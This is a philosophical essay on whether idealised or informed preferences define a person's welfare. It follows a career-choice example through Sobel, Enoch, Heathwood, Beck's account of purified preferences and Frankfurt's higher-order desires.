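Suppose Mara performs for a year and now values musical expression at 7 instead of 4. She also knows what hours lawyers work, so law scores 2 and nursing 5. Music has moved from last in her ranking to first. If the year put her in the conditions that define idealised preferences, music was the best career for her all along and her original rating of 4 was a mistake.

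Whether the year did that depends on how it changed her. Perhaps she had imagined that performing meant being stared at, and found it was more like a conversation. She had always valued music as a way of reaching people, but had been applying that standard to a false picture of performing. In that case, the 7 corrects the 4 much as the truth about lawyers' evenings corrected her ranking.

But perhaps her picture of performing was accurate from the start. She practised five hours a day, lost touch with friends who weren't musicians, and came to care about applause. In that case her preference changed, but nothing she learned showed that the old one was mistaken. If she gave up music and her interest fell back to 4, there would be just as much reason to treat the 4 as a correction of the 7.

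One could try to tell these cases apart by asking whether the earlier Mara would have changed her mind had she known what the later Mara knows. If a single evening on stage would have moved her most of the way to 7, she probably lacked information. If it would have taken the whole year, the case is less clear, because some things take a long time to learn and people also change in other ways over a year. Perhaps learning moved her from 4 to 6 and habit moved her from 6 to 7. She might not be able to tell, and an outsider would have even less evidence.

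The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Mara spent her year on a stage. A year of nursing might have raised useful work from 5 to 8. The obvious remedy is to give the adviser both experiences.

### Fitting several lives into one mind

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable, and gwern sets out the structure of his argument in a LessWrong post, *Against utilitarianism*. An adviser who only reads about the careers misses whatever can be learned only from experience, so she has to live them. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, she will already have been a lawyer and a nurse by her first concert, so she can't find out what it is like for a nervous beginner who has been neither. Sobel's own example is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer, which nobody could experience after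 trying the alternatives.

The order in which the adviser tries the careers can also change her advice. If she performs first and nurses afterwards, she might finish with 7 for musical expression and 6 for useful work. If she nurses first, applause might seem trivial to her, and she might finish with 5 and 8. She would give Mara opposite advice in the two cases, even though she spent a year in each career both times.

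Amnesia would solve the problem of memory, because the adviser could forget each life before beginning the next, and every first concert would really be a first. But she would then judge the musician's life by a musician's concerns and the nurse's life by a nurse's, and she would have no obvious way to combine the verdicts if they disagreed.

Connie Rosati's objections, which Norlin (1995) reviews, concern the adviser's character. A person might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already have a certain kind of character. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

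Rosati also doubts that we have to care what such an adviser wants. Someone who bluntly points out her friends' faults may lack empathy, while her adviser needs empathy to understand what the friends feel, so the adviser's wishes might mean nothing to her. In Norlin's example, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it. This is a difficulty for Railton, who wanted a person's good not to alienate her. He can reply that he only required it to attract her if she were rational and aware, but then it may well not appeal to her as she actually is.

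Rosati also argues that full-information theories can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be, because they start from a person's current motives and her ideals may conflict with those. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals can count among her motives. That helps if the unempathetic friend already wishes she were kinder, but without that wish she still has no reason of her own to listen.

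Brandt's test runs into difficulty even with a single life. In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman 1988), David Velleman objects that a person can represent the same facts in different ways, and that her desires may respond differently to each. Mara could read that a musician spends thirty hours a week practising alone, or watch a film of those hours, or of the concert they lead up to. All of these are accurate, and a demand for more vividness doesn't determine which she should dwell on. It may even bias the result, since her father's face when he hears about law school is easier to picture than ten thousand slightly better evenings.

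Defenders' replies vary a good deal in strength. According to gwern, the argument requires an adviser who never errs, which is too much to ask of any moral theory. One could always invent a case that depends on an unanswerable question, such as a bomb that goes off if a certain computer program ever halts. This reply suits theorists who think that informed preferences track value. But if the adviser's preferences are what make music good for Mara, the adviser can't be wrong about whether it is good for her, so there are no errors to forgive.

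Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis the post discusses, denies that the adviser has to live the lives. He doesn't see how knowing what something is like could be an evaluation of it. He may be right about that, but Mara's evaluation of performing changed when she learned what it was like, and that is enough for Sobel's argument.

A better proposal, from a commenter on the post, is that neither of two lives is better for a person if some well-informed versions of her recommend one and others recommend the other. Mara's advisers disagree about music and nursing, but they all put both careers above law, which stays at 2 whichever order they try things in. So the theorist can still say that Mara was wrong to rank law first. The same approach works for Velleman's problem if the theorist relies only on preferences that stay the same however one represents the facts. It leaves many choices undecided,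 perhaps including the one between music and nursing that Mara now cares about most. But the lack of a right answer may not surprise someone who finds that choice agonising.

A theory can also require less than full information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments work only against theories that require knowing everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept one that required only what a person is capable of knowing. Mark Murphy makes the same point about Sobel. Such a theory then needs a limit on what information to include. Don Loeb objects that if the limit were the science of the person's own day, what is good for her would depend implausibly on when she lived.

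### Whether actual desires need idealising

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, thinks most of this machinery is unnecessary. He defends a theory based on the desires people actually have. On his theory, each satisfied basic desire is good for a person in proportion to its strength, each frustrated one is bad in the same proportion, and the value of a life is the sum. Critics say that such a theory must be false because getting what we want is sometimes bad for us. Heathwood replies that they confuse what is bad in itself with what is bad all things considered, meaning that the person's life would have gone better without it.

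Heathwood's first example is a thirsty man who wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Suppose his thirst has strength 5 and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 30. If he drinks, his total is 5 − 30 = −25. If he doesn't, it is −5. So the theory already implies that drinking would be bad for him overall, without appeal to what he would want if he knew about the pollution. To show that quenching his thirst is still good in itself, Heathwood compares the two lives only up to the moment before the illness starts, when the man is better off if he has drunk.

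Going to the dentist is a similar case. Someone who knows he needs a tooth drilled may still want to stay away, even though the toothache will frustrate far more of his desires than the drilling would. If he were going to die straight after the appointment anyway, he would do better to skip it.

Heathwood also holds that getting a thing benefits a person only if he still wants it while he has it. He imagines that a night of infomercials leaves him wanting nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. Getting it does him no good if he no longer wants it when it arrives. If he is delighted with it, he is better off, although buying it may still have been a mistake if it exceeded his budget.

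This requirement measures a career in music by how much Mara would want musical expression while she was a musician, and a career in nursing by how much she would want useful work while she was a nurse. If those figures are 7 and 8, nursing is the better career for her. Mara's desires within each life settle how good that life is, so no adviser has to live both lives or remember them in the right order, and Sobel's objection doesn't arise.

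A drawback of this approach is that the theorist has to compare the strength of a musician's desires with the strength of a nurse's. The utility numbers that decision theory gets from gambles don't allow that, any more than they allow comparisons between Mara and her friend. Heathwood would also count the 7 in full whether Mara learned something on stage or merely got into the habit of wanting applause. On his theory, her initial 4 was a poor forecast of what she would come to want, but it may not have been a mistake in any other sense.

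Heathwood himself thinks the simple theory is probably false, because it counts desires about matters remote from a person's own life. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a stranger on a train, hope that he succeeds, and never hear of him again. Better information wouldn't do much to solve this problem, since you might still wish him well however much you knew.

### Informed but not ideal

Fumagalli looks for a position between actual preferences and those of a perfect adviser. He bases welfare on the preferences a person can form with accurate information and considered judgement, and requires them to be reasonably consistent. He regards the version that asks for complete information and unlimited cognitive powers as untenable. If he needs an adviser at all, it is Mara herself after she has checked the facts and thought them over.

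Sugden and others object that such theories imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose coherent preferences her psychology distorts. Fumagalli answers that the theories' conditions apply to preferences, not to the process that produced them. He points to a method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel devised for economists, which counts one option as better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with circumstances irrelevant to her welfare, the answer is indeterminate, unless some of the choices rest on a demonstrable mistake. Suppose Mara applies to law school mistaken about a lawyer's working hours, though a prospectus in her bag gives the real ones. An economist can discount that application without supposing that there is a wiser Mara inside her.

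Critics also doubt that anybody can work out what people's informed preferences are. Fumagalli replies that economists can use evidence other than people's choices. They can ask factual questions to check whether people understood their options, or use eye tracking to check whether people looked at them. The result may be only a range, such as the least to the most that somebody would pay for something.

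Fumagalli is less convincing about why welfare should consist in satisfying informed preferences. He says that well-informed preferences tend to bring people "higher welfare-relevant payoffs" than ill-informed ones. If welfare just is the satisfaction of informed preferences, that is true by definition. If the payoffs are something else, informed preferences look like good evidence of welfare, which is all that critics such as Daniel Hausman think they are. Fumagalli adds that rival theories have disputed cases too, which is true but gives no reason to prefer his theory.

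Thoma has argued that evaluations of welfare should start from fundamental desires, which deliberation shouldn't change, rather than from the preferences people form by deliberating. Fumagalli replies that deliberation may start from a desire and still correct it. That seems right, and anyone who hopes to correct starting preferences needs it to be true.

His theory also has to specify how much information is enough, and he allows the answer to vary with the person and the choice. For Mara, the answer determines which career leads. Once she knows lawyers' hours, nursing leads at 5. After a year of performing, music leads at 7. Either could count as having accurate information about the options. She could decide for herself how much to find out before choosing, but the answer would then depend on one of her starting preferences, and someone who is afraid of the stage may prefer not to know.

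## Whether idealising preferences assumes an independent standard of value

Mara rated musical expression at 4 before her year of performing and at 7 afterwards. If music already had some value for her, a theorist could say the year helped her see it. But in preference-based ethics her preferences ground that value, so the theorist has to explain why the 7 should count and the 4 should not. Enoch (2005) argued in *Why idealize?* that defenders of idealised preferences generally have no good explanation, whether their theories concern welfare, reasons for action or morality.

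### Charging the batteries

Someone who uses a watch to tell the time has reason to keep its batteries charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to be right. Enoch then imagines that the reading on his watch determined the time. In that case, he writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and he would have no such reason to charge the batteries.

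Put Mara's preferences in place of the watch, and the argument runs as follows.

1. The natural reason for improving a procedure is that the improved version tracks some independent fact more reliably.
2. If Mara's preferences ground what is good for her, there is no independent fact about her good for them to track.
3. So a preference-based theorist can't give this reason for replacing her actual preferences with idealised ones.
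4. Unless the theorist has another reason, she must either keep Mara's actual preferences or admit that the idealised ones only track value.

Realists avoid this problem. Jurjako (2026) explains in *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* that people who believe in mind-independent reasons can say that ideal conditions are the ones that let us discover those reasons.

A theory of actual preferences does better than Enoch allows, at least when someone is mistaken about what a glass contains. Enoch considers keeping actual preferences hopeless because of cases like one of Bernard Williams's, in which a man orders a gin and tonic and the waiter brings him a glass of petrol. The man wants to drink what is in the glass, but drinking it would obviously not be good for him. Heathwood and Hubin, who both rely on actual desires, can explain why he shouldn't drink it.

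### Four reasons for idealising

Sobel sets out four reasons for idealising that Enoch considers on the theorist's behalf. One, drawn from the watch example, is that ideal conditions help people to track value, but premise 2 rules this out.

The theorist might say instead that idealised preferences give the right verdicts, including about petrol. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument. But many different theories could fit the same verdicts, and he thinks a theorist who adds full information just to remove counterexamples has patched her theory without explaining it. Sobel answers that this would be a strange way to rig a theory, since critics regularly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. This fairly answers the suspicion that theorists chose full information to reach conclusions they already held. But a theorist could still be patching her theory in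 a more modest way, because she can know that information would put the man off the petrol without knowing how it would change his other preferences.

Lewis appealed to ordinary practice. People who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and they put more trust in the wants they form that way. Enoch agrees that they do this, but he thinks they do it because they believe, at least implicitly, in values that don't depend on what they want. He gives the analogy of an atheist who says that an act is religiously required if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it was. Believers do listen to prophets, but only because they think prophets are in touch with God. The atheist thinks this practice rests on a mistake, so she can't cite it to support her theory.

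This disagreement depends on a partly empirical premise about what ordinary thought assumes. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) cites surveys in which people without philosophical training often don't treat moral questions as clearly objective. In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) doubts that the surveys show this. Researchers typically describe two people who disagree about a moral issue and ask whether both could be right. Somebody who says yes might only mean that an act can be wrong in one situation and permissible in another, which objectivists believe too. Jurjako replies that neutral results would still help him, because Enoch needs ordinary thought to be committed to independent values, which neutral evidence doesn't establish. The dispute is then about the burden of proof rather than the premise. Enoch can say,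 as he did in 2005, that what matters is what the practice implicitly commits people to, not what they tell researchers about it.

The remaining reason for idealising is revisionary. A theorist can admit that ordinary thought assumes independent values, argue that there are none, and propose idealised preferences as a replacement that preserves as much of ordinary thought as possible. Enoch concedes that such a theorist "is in better shape". He concludes only that a theory of idealised responses is unlikely to have a good reason for idealising unless it is revisionary. As Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories as revisionary, so the objection applies to fewer theorists than it first seemed to.

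The revisionist still has to show that the replacement is worth having. Sun argues that a revision shouldn't take away people's reasons for talking about the subject. He suggests that people have a concept of a moral reason because some things seem to matter regardless of what anyone wants. If nothing does, he asks, why not drop the concept? This worry is serious for a preference-based theory of morality but much less so for a theory of welfare. Mara can ask which career would be best for her without supposing that any career matters regardless of what people want.

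### Finding out what an option is like

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising, which is also the one most of its defenders had in mind. Suppose an ice-cream maker wants to know which flavour Mara likes best. Careful testers would have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she was about equally hungry for each. They would also vary the order, in case the toothpaste she used that morning spoiled whichever flavour came first. They could run the test double-blind, so that nobody involved was hoping for a particular result. These precautions help her taste what each flavour is really like, and one can see their point without knowing which flavour is her favourite or ought to be.

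Sobel believes that information does the same for bigger choices. It helps Mara track independent facts, but these are facts about what performing or nursing would be like for her, including how it would feel, not facts about value. He borrows a phrase from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted the person to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what she would be getting. Without that forecast, Sobel says, her preference is in a sense for the option as she falsely imagines it, not as it is.

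This reply also helps to decide which conditions to idealise, a task Brandt's test handled badly. Picturing bedsores every morning at breakfast would give Mara a worse forecast of nursing, because bedsores would take up a far larger share of her attention than of a nurse's working day. Sobel can therefore reject this treatment without first deciding whether nursing is good for her. By the same reasoning, the 7 she gives musical expression should replace the 4 only to the extent that her year of performing corrected her picture of life on stage.

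The ice-cream test may be persuasive only because everybody assumes that Mara wants the flavour she will enjoy most. If so, the test finds a means to an end she already has, much as the truth about lawyers' hours did, and leaves her basic preferences unchanged. Sobel replies that Enoch can't make this objection, because Enoch thinks that even Hubin, who counts only basic desires and what would satisfy them, must justify favouring those desires over others. That is a good answer to Enoch, but other critics could still raise the objection. Sobel would have a better example in a preference for something other than enjoyment, such as Mara's desire for useful work for its own sake. If a year on the wards showed her that being useful was nothing like what she had imagined, she might stop wanting it, and Sobel could say that she had never really wanted what being useful turned out to be.

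Enoch's reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the complaint that philosophers who reduce normative facts to people's responses usually privilege some responses instead of counting all actual ones. On this view, Sobel has to both pick out a natural group of preferences and explain why that group, and no other, makes things valuable.

Sobel's original article contains the beginnings of an explanation. If Mara benefits from getting something because she wants it, the theorist has to distinguish wanting that thing from wanting something else that she has mistaken for it. The preference-based idea itself creates the need for this distinction, which requires no view about what is worth wanting. This seems to be the strongest point in Sobel's favour. But he admits that we can also sensibly say that a misinformed person wants the thing. His argument therefore depends on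 the premise that an ill-informed want has less authority because it is less truly a want for its object. A critic could accept his description of such wants but deny that it affects their authority.

### Whether actual preferences need no defence

Enoch also argues that the burden of proof falls on those who idealise. He says the ideas that make preference-based theories attractive are about people as they actually are. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch thinks nobody would have idealised people's actual responses if those responses had given the right verdicts. He admits that a lot depends on whether the original ideas favour actual preferences in particular. If they favoured preferences in general, actual or idealised, the better verdicts of idealised preferences would be reason enough to choose them.

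Sobel has the stronger argument in this exchange. People in a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires one would form on hearing the answer were alien to oneself. Parents who tell a child to try a new food because she might like it are appealing to what would please her. Williams required only that a reason be capable of motivating someone. If he had required reasons to motivate people as they are, nobody could fail to be moved by a reason she had. Sobel adds that a theory that counted every actual desire would count even those from which the person feels alienated.

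Still, Sobel's examples of restaurants and new foods involve little information. Rosati worried about an adviser who knows vastly more than the person she advises and may have a quite different character. Sobel shows that idealising needn't alienate people, which is enough to deny Enoch his default, but his examples give less support to theories that idealise more.

A similar dispute arose between Jurjako and one of his critics, Regan Reitsma, who prefers to rely on actual desires. The man with the petrol, whom Reitsma calls Sippy, wants a gin and tonic. On Reitsma's view, a desire gives reasons only for what would in fact satisfy it, so Sippy has no reason to drink from the glass. Reitsma adds that reflection might do harm. If Sippy thought hard enough about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened to drink in a bar again, and it is hard to see why that hypothetical fear should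 determine what he has reason to do now.

Jurjako suggests that Reitsma is idealising without noticing, because what is advisable for Sippy is what a better-informed version of him would advise. This seems too quick, since we can know that petrol doesn't satisfy a desire for gin without asking what a better-informed Sippy would advise. Jurjako is more convincing when he asks why a theorist should treat certain desires as basic and refuse to let reflection change them, since people sometimes lose or revise desires they once regarded as basic. Sippy's case can't settle that question, because his desire for gin was never in doubt.

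### Green lettuce and red lamps

Jurjako's own answer to Enoch relies on an analogy with colour. According to one theory, lettuce is green because ordinary perceivers judge it to be green in normal light. Under a red lamp, the same lettuce looks nearly black. Someone who wants to know its colour should look at it in daylight, even though on this theory its colour depends on how people respond to it. She is trying to find out something that doesn't depend on how the lettuce looks to her *now*, but it may still depend on how it looks to people in general.

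The analogy exposes a gap in the argument about the watch. What Mara would prefer with better information doesn't depend on what she prefers today. She can be wrong about it and can try to find out. So a theorist who defines her good by informed preferences can give her an ordinary reason to gather information.

Jurjako applies the idea to reasons for action. On his definition, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact in conditions where she is rational. He uses a thin notion of rationality, close to taking effective means to one's ends, and doesn't try to define it in wholly non-normative terms. Voin Milevski, another of his critics, objects that this is circular. If the correct judgements about reasons are just those that a rational person would endorse, we seem to have no independent ground for calling any judgement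 incorrect. Jurjako replies that his definition states what reasons are, which is a separate question from how people find out about them. Colour is a good precedent for this reply. Lettuce is green only because of how humans respond to it, but someone who judges its colour under a red lamp can still be wrong.

Tanyi doubts that reasons are like colours in this respect. Reasons may lose their authority if they turn out to depend on human responses, whereas little changes if colours turn out to depend on human eyes. Jurjako accepts that reasons would lose the kind of authority Parfit wanted, which holds whatever anyone is like, but denies that they would lose all authority, because standards of rationality remain and people can fail to meet them.

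It is harder for Jurjako to explain why a theory should define reasons or welfare by *these* conditions. He says that a theory has to distinguish appearance from reality, so that people can be mistaken about their reasons. But nearly any conditions would allow for mistakes. If Mara's good were whatever she would prefer after three glasses of wine, she could be wrong about it when sober. Daylight is a reasonable standard for colour because human colour vision is most reliable for recognising things in that light. A theory of preferences needs a similar explanation for its conditions, and Sobel's appeal to accurate forecasts could provide one. The two replies are stronger together because Jurjako shows how there can be something to get right, and Sobel offers a reason for thinking that information is what people need to get it right.

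### When an idealised theory stops being subjective

Dorsey, who bases welfare on people's idealised beliefs about their own good, thinks both sides have confused different roles that idealisation can play. In a lecture, he argued that subjectivism's central idea requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. His theory of welfare suggests one way to understand this. Making Mara's judgements about her own good coherent might show what she values, without replacing it with what a wiser woman would value. Enoch's question would then be easy to answer, because a theory that gives authority to her point of view has to establish what that point of view is. However, a theorist who also wants to correct her false beliefs about the careers still has to justify bringing in information.

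Whether a theory can idealise and remain subjective also depends on what "subjective" means. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, argue that rival accounts of the distinction classify theories differently and change the force of familiar arguments. On their own "Revised Euthyphronic View", a theory is subjective because of the normative role it gives to warrantless attitudes in grounding well-being. Roughly, a warrantless attitude is one that the worth of its object doesn't call for, such as Popeye's liking for spinach.

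This proposal suggests a more precise test than whether a theory idealises at all. If the ideal conditions only correct Mara's picture of her options, her resulting preference needs no warrant, whatever it is, and the theory is still subjective. If the conditions also require her to prefer what deserves to be preferred, an independent standard determines what is valuable and her preference only tracks it. Sobel's requirement of an accurate forecast passes this test. Smith's requirement of correct deliberation might not, depending on what makes deliberation correct. Enoch's suspicion is therefore sound for some idealised theories, and finding out which means examining each theory's conditions.

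### Cake or fruit

Economists who advise governments face the same problem in practice, because most of them measure welfare by preferences that they assume to be consistent. Experiments have made this assumption hard to maintain. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose an apple or a chocolate bar to receive a week later. The workers' choices depended on whether they made them early or late in the afternoon. Many behavioural economists respond by trying to recover "purified" preferences from people's inconsistent choices, and they use these to judge what would make people better off.

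Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, describes a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for it, but who still goes on them occasionally and regrets each one immediately afterwards. Today she can have cake or fruit, and she prefers the cake. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer the fruit if she were fully rational.

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that purification makes no sense without a rational agent inside the person. As Beck (2022) reconstructs their argument in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, one psychological mechanism would have to generate consistent preferences, and a shell of other mechanisms would have to distort them. The woman at the counter would have an inner agent who wants fruit and a shell that makes her reach for the cake. In Enoch's terms, the inner agent's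 preferences were supposed to be the time, and her choices were a badly maintained watch. But no plausible psychological theory supports this picture, they argue, and without an inner agent economists have nothing to recover.

The three economists add that purification might just be a way of tidying data to fit a model. A model of unemployment may give every job seeker a single location, although some people have two homes and others have none, so someone has to assign them a location more or less arbitrarily. But if economists record a preference for fruit because their model can't represent the woman's real preferences, they have imposed their own standards on her. As Beck says, the recorded preference would then be poor evidence about her welfare.

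Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hoped to avoid imposing standards on anyone. They recommend "nudges", such as displaying fruit before cake in a cafeteria, and say that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". But the same person may judge fruit better when planning her week and cake better at the counter. Sugden questioned whether people who eat unhealthily generally want to be nudged. Sunstein replied that people often have a clear preference beforehand, which the nudge helps them satisfy, and that many others admit to a problem of self-control and would welcome help. He accepted, however, that people's own judgement doesn't settle which nudge to use when they would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards. For those cases he suggested looking at what informed and active choosers select, or inquiring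 directly into welfare. A direct inquiry into welfare needs some standard other than people's own judgements.

According to Beck, Hausman's critics and defenders were deadlocked because nobody had explained in detail what purified preferences are if not the output of an inner agent. Beck's explanation uses structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how she came to have them. He takes one of its requirements from Broome. If someone intends an end, believes that a certain means is necessary for it, and believes that taking this means is up to her, then she is irrational unless she intends to take it. The woman intends to stay healthy. If she also believes that choosing the fruit is necessary for this and that the choice is hers, her intention to take the cake doesn't fit with her other attitudes. For Beck, her purified preferences are those of a version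 of her who meets all such requirements and whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her own. If that version takes the fruit, the woman's purified preference is for the fruit, and the economist needn't claim that any part of the real woman was secretly choosing it.

This answers the charge of bad psychology but brings back Mara's problem with her cycle. The woman would also be consistent if she gave up her aim of staying healthy, or if she reasonably decided that one slice of cake won't make her ill. Each of these repairs changes one main attitude. Beck recommends the smallest overall change but relies on intuition to judge how large a change is. In Hausman's case, this does favour the fruit, because if the woman gave up her aim of staying healthy, she would also have to give up her regret and her general concern for her health. Someone who loved cake and cared little about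 her health might change less by abandoning her diet.

Beck recognises this problem and another he finds in Thoma's work. If the woman doesn't actually have the purified preference, why would satisfying it do her any good? He adopts an account Hausman developed with the economist Michael McPherson, on which preferences are evidence of welfare but don't constitute it. They are good evidence if they concern the person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and contain no rational flaws. It therefore doesn't matter that her preference for fruit is hypothetical, since satisfying it isn't what makes the fruit good for her. Beck also needs the principle that if a person's preferences would be a good guide to her welfare once her attitudes were consistent, they are a good guide to it now. He supports this with widely shared opinions about what is good for people, and accepts that some economists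 will dislike relying on such opinions because they wanted to stay neutral about welfare.

Beck's position illustrates Enoch's argument very well. Beck can explain why economists should purify preferences because, on the account he adopts, welfare doesn't depend on the preferences they purify. An economist who thinks that preferences make things good for people would have to rely on Sobel's reason instead. That reason may well not support choosing the fruit, because the woman at the counter has eaten a great deal of cake and already knows what it is like and how she will feel afterwards.

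## Preferences about one's own preferences

Even if better information can't stop the woman at the counter from wanting cake, she may wish she wanted it less. In the fourth reply to the circularity objection, the theorist uses such wishes to deny premise 2 of the argument. The theorist compares Mara's desire for her father's approval with her wish to care less about it, not with how desirable his approval is.

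Mara's ranking of the careers can be complete and transitive even if she wishes one of the desires behind it were weaker, so a check for consistency wouldn't reveal this conflict.

### Frankfurt's addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the standard account of preferences about one's own preferences. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it. Usually, though, people also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

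Harry Frankfurt compares three addicts who all give in to the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. By identifying with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own", so he can say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded.

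A preference-based theorist could count only the desires a person endorses. Taking a drug would then do an unwilling addict no good, however much he craved it. This approach also avoids the problem that Felicity poses for Dorsey, since she has no beliefs about her own good but could still wish that some of her desires were stronger or weaker.

But this theory can't correct the wanton addict, who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on, and by its standard the willing addict needs no correction, because he wants to be moved by his craving. Frankfurt was explaining free will, not value, and he warns in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously. He says these volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences".

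### Desiring to desire

Lewis used higher-order desires to explain value. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. In this sense, the unwilling addict desires the drug but doesn't value it. Mara's case is less clear, because she wants to care less about her father's approval, not to stop caring altogether.

The idea is older than Lewis. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces it to a paper that Bertrand Russell read to the Apostles, a secret society, in 1897. G. E. Moore attacked it in *Principia Ethica* without naming Russell, and Lewis is said to have joked that he was the person Moore had warned people against. According to Pigden, the definition is attractive because it connects value with motivation. If thinking something good means wanting to want it, then people whose desires are as they wish them to be will also want what they think good.

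Moore objected that we can sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good. If "good" meant "what we desire ...", the question would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Many philosophers no longer think this argument shows that goodness is a separate property, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Pigden thinks a modified version of the argument still refutes Lewis's definition, because Lewis offered it as an account of what "good" means.

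Moore's question also matters in practice for Mara. A friend who sneers at dutiful daughters may have given her the wish to care less about approval, and she can reasonably ask whether it is a good wish to have. If the theorist has to answer yes because the wish is of a higher order, the original objection applies again one level up, since preferences about preferences could then never be mistaken.

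### Whether higher-order desires have any authority

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is just another desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins. If a third-order desire is needed to settle this, the same problem arises for it.

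Frankfurt foresaw this series of ever-higher desires and thought a person could end it by committing herself decisively to a first-order desire, because her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that simply refusing to go higher is arbitrary. He argued that if commitment is what matters, the orders of desire are irrelevant, because she could commit herself directly to a course of action. He thinks people usually do this, asking what is most worth doing and only afterwards wanting the corresponding desire to prevail.

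One of Watson's examples shows that higher-order desires can be a very poor guide to which desires are mistaken. A man thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason at all to act on them. If he also wants to be rid of them, a theorist who always sides with the higher-order desire must treat the inclinations as the mistake, but many people would say the mistake is his rejection of them. Watson also describes someone who is reluctant to move away from her family only because of her upbringing, and who no longer judges that she ought to stay. Mara may feel the same about her father. But an upbringing can just as easily produce a wish to be rid of a desire.

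Michael Smith raised a related doubt about Lewis's view in *The Moral Problem*. If valuing is a matter of higher-order desire, it is unclear why it should belong to the second order rather than the third or fourth, and any choice looks arbitrary. *Book Review : Michael Smith, the Moral Problem* (2013) mentions another difficulty, that values understood as second-order desires don't seem to imply rationality.

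Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014) point out in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that an alcoholic may sincerely want not to act on her desire to drink, even though that desire is a central part of who she is and she could not honestly disown it. On their view, an attitude is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it tends to survive experience, new information and reflection. By that test, a woman's lifelong attachment to her father's approval may be more her own than the resolution she made last month to outgrow it.

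However, they distinguish the attitudes a person has from the ones she should have, and robustness bears only on those she has. In one of their examples, a mother is certain that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. Her belief is extremely robust, but only because she ignores the evidence.

Sayre-McCord and Smith also discuss Michael Bratman's proposal, which replaces higher-order desires with policies about which desires to treat as giving reasons. Mara might adopt a policy of ignoring her father's approval whenever she makes a decision about work. Unlike a passing wish, such a policy organises her life over time. If she could have the policy and still believe that his approval gives her a reason, they doubt that the policy makes the difference Bratman wants. If she couldn't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to judging that his approval gives her no reason. A preference-based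 theorist would then have to explain what makes that judgement correct.

### What Mara's wish can change

Suppose the theorist ignores these doubts and removes approval from Mara's total because she wishes she didn't care about it. Law as she first imagined it falls from 6 to 4, and nursing ranks first with 5. Her wish could therefore have corrected her first choice while she still believed that lawyers had free evenings. Once she knows their hours, law ranks last even if approval counts, so the wish doesn't change the ranking.

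A preference about her own preferences matters more if her father's approval is worth 6 to her, because law then stays first whatever hours lawyers work. If she hates depending so much on his opinion, her wish to depend on it less gives the theorist a reason to rank nursing first. The facts about lawyers' hours and the check for consistency couldn't provide that reason.

But a wish to care less doesn't specify how much less. If the theorist reduces the value of approval from 6 to 5.5, law is still ahead. The theorist also has to decide whether the wish reduces what approval is worth to her now or, as Hubin would say, only gives her a reason to change.

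On Hubin's view, her wish to care less about her father's opinion can be one more item in the calculation. Suppose nursing in another city would loosen her attachment to his opinion, while practising law among his friends would not. If the wish has strength 2, nursing scores 5 + 2 = 7, against 6 for law. Watson's objection doesn't apply to this version, because it gives the higher-order preference no special authority. But this version also corrects less, since a weak wish can be outweighed. If the wish had strength ½, nursing would score 5½, law would still score 6, and she would go on caring about approval more than she wanted to.

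### Letting Mara choose her adviser

A person can also have preferences about how to revise her preferences. Mara might trust what she would want after a good night's sleep but not after three glasses of wine. A theorist could use these preferences to choose between the rival definitions of better conditions, instead of imposing one on her.

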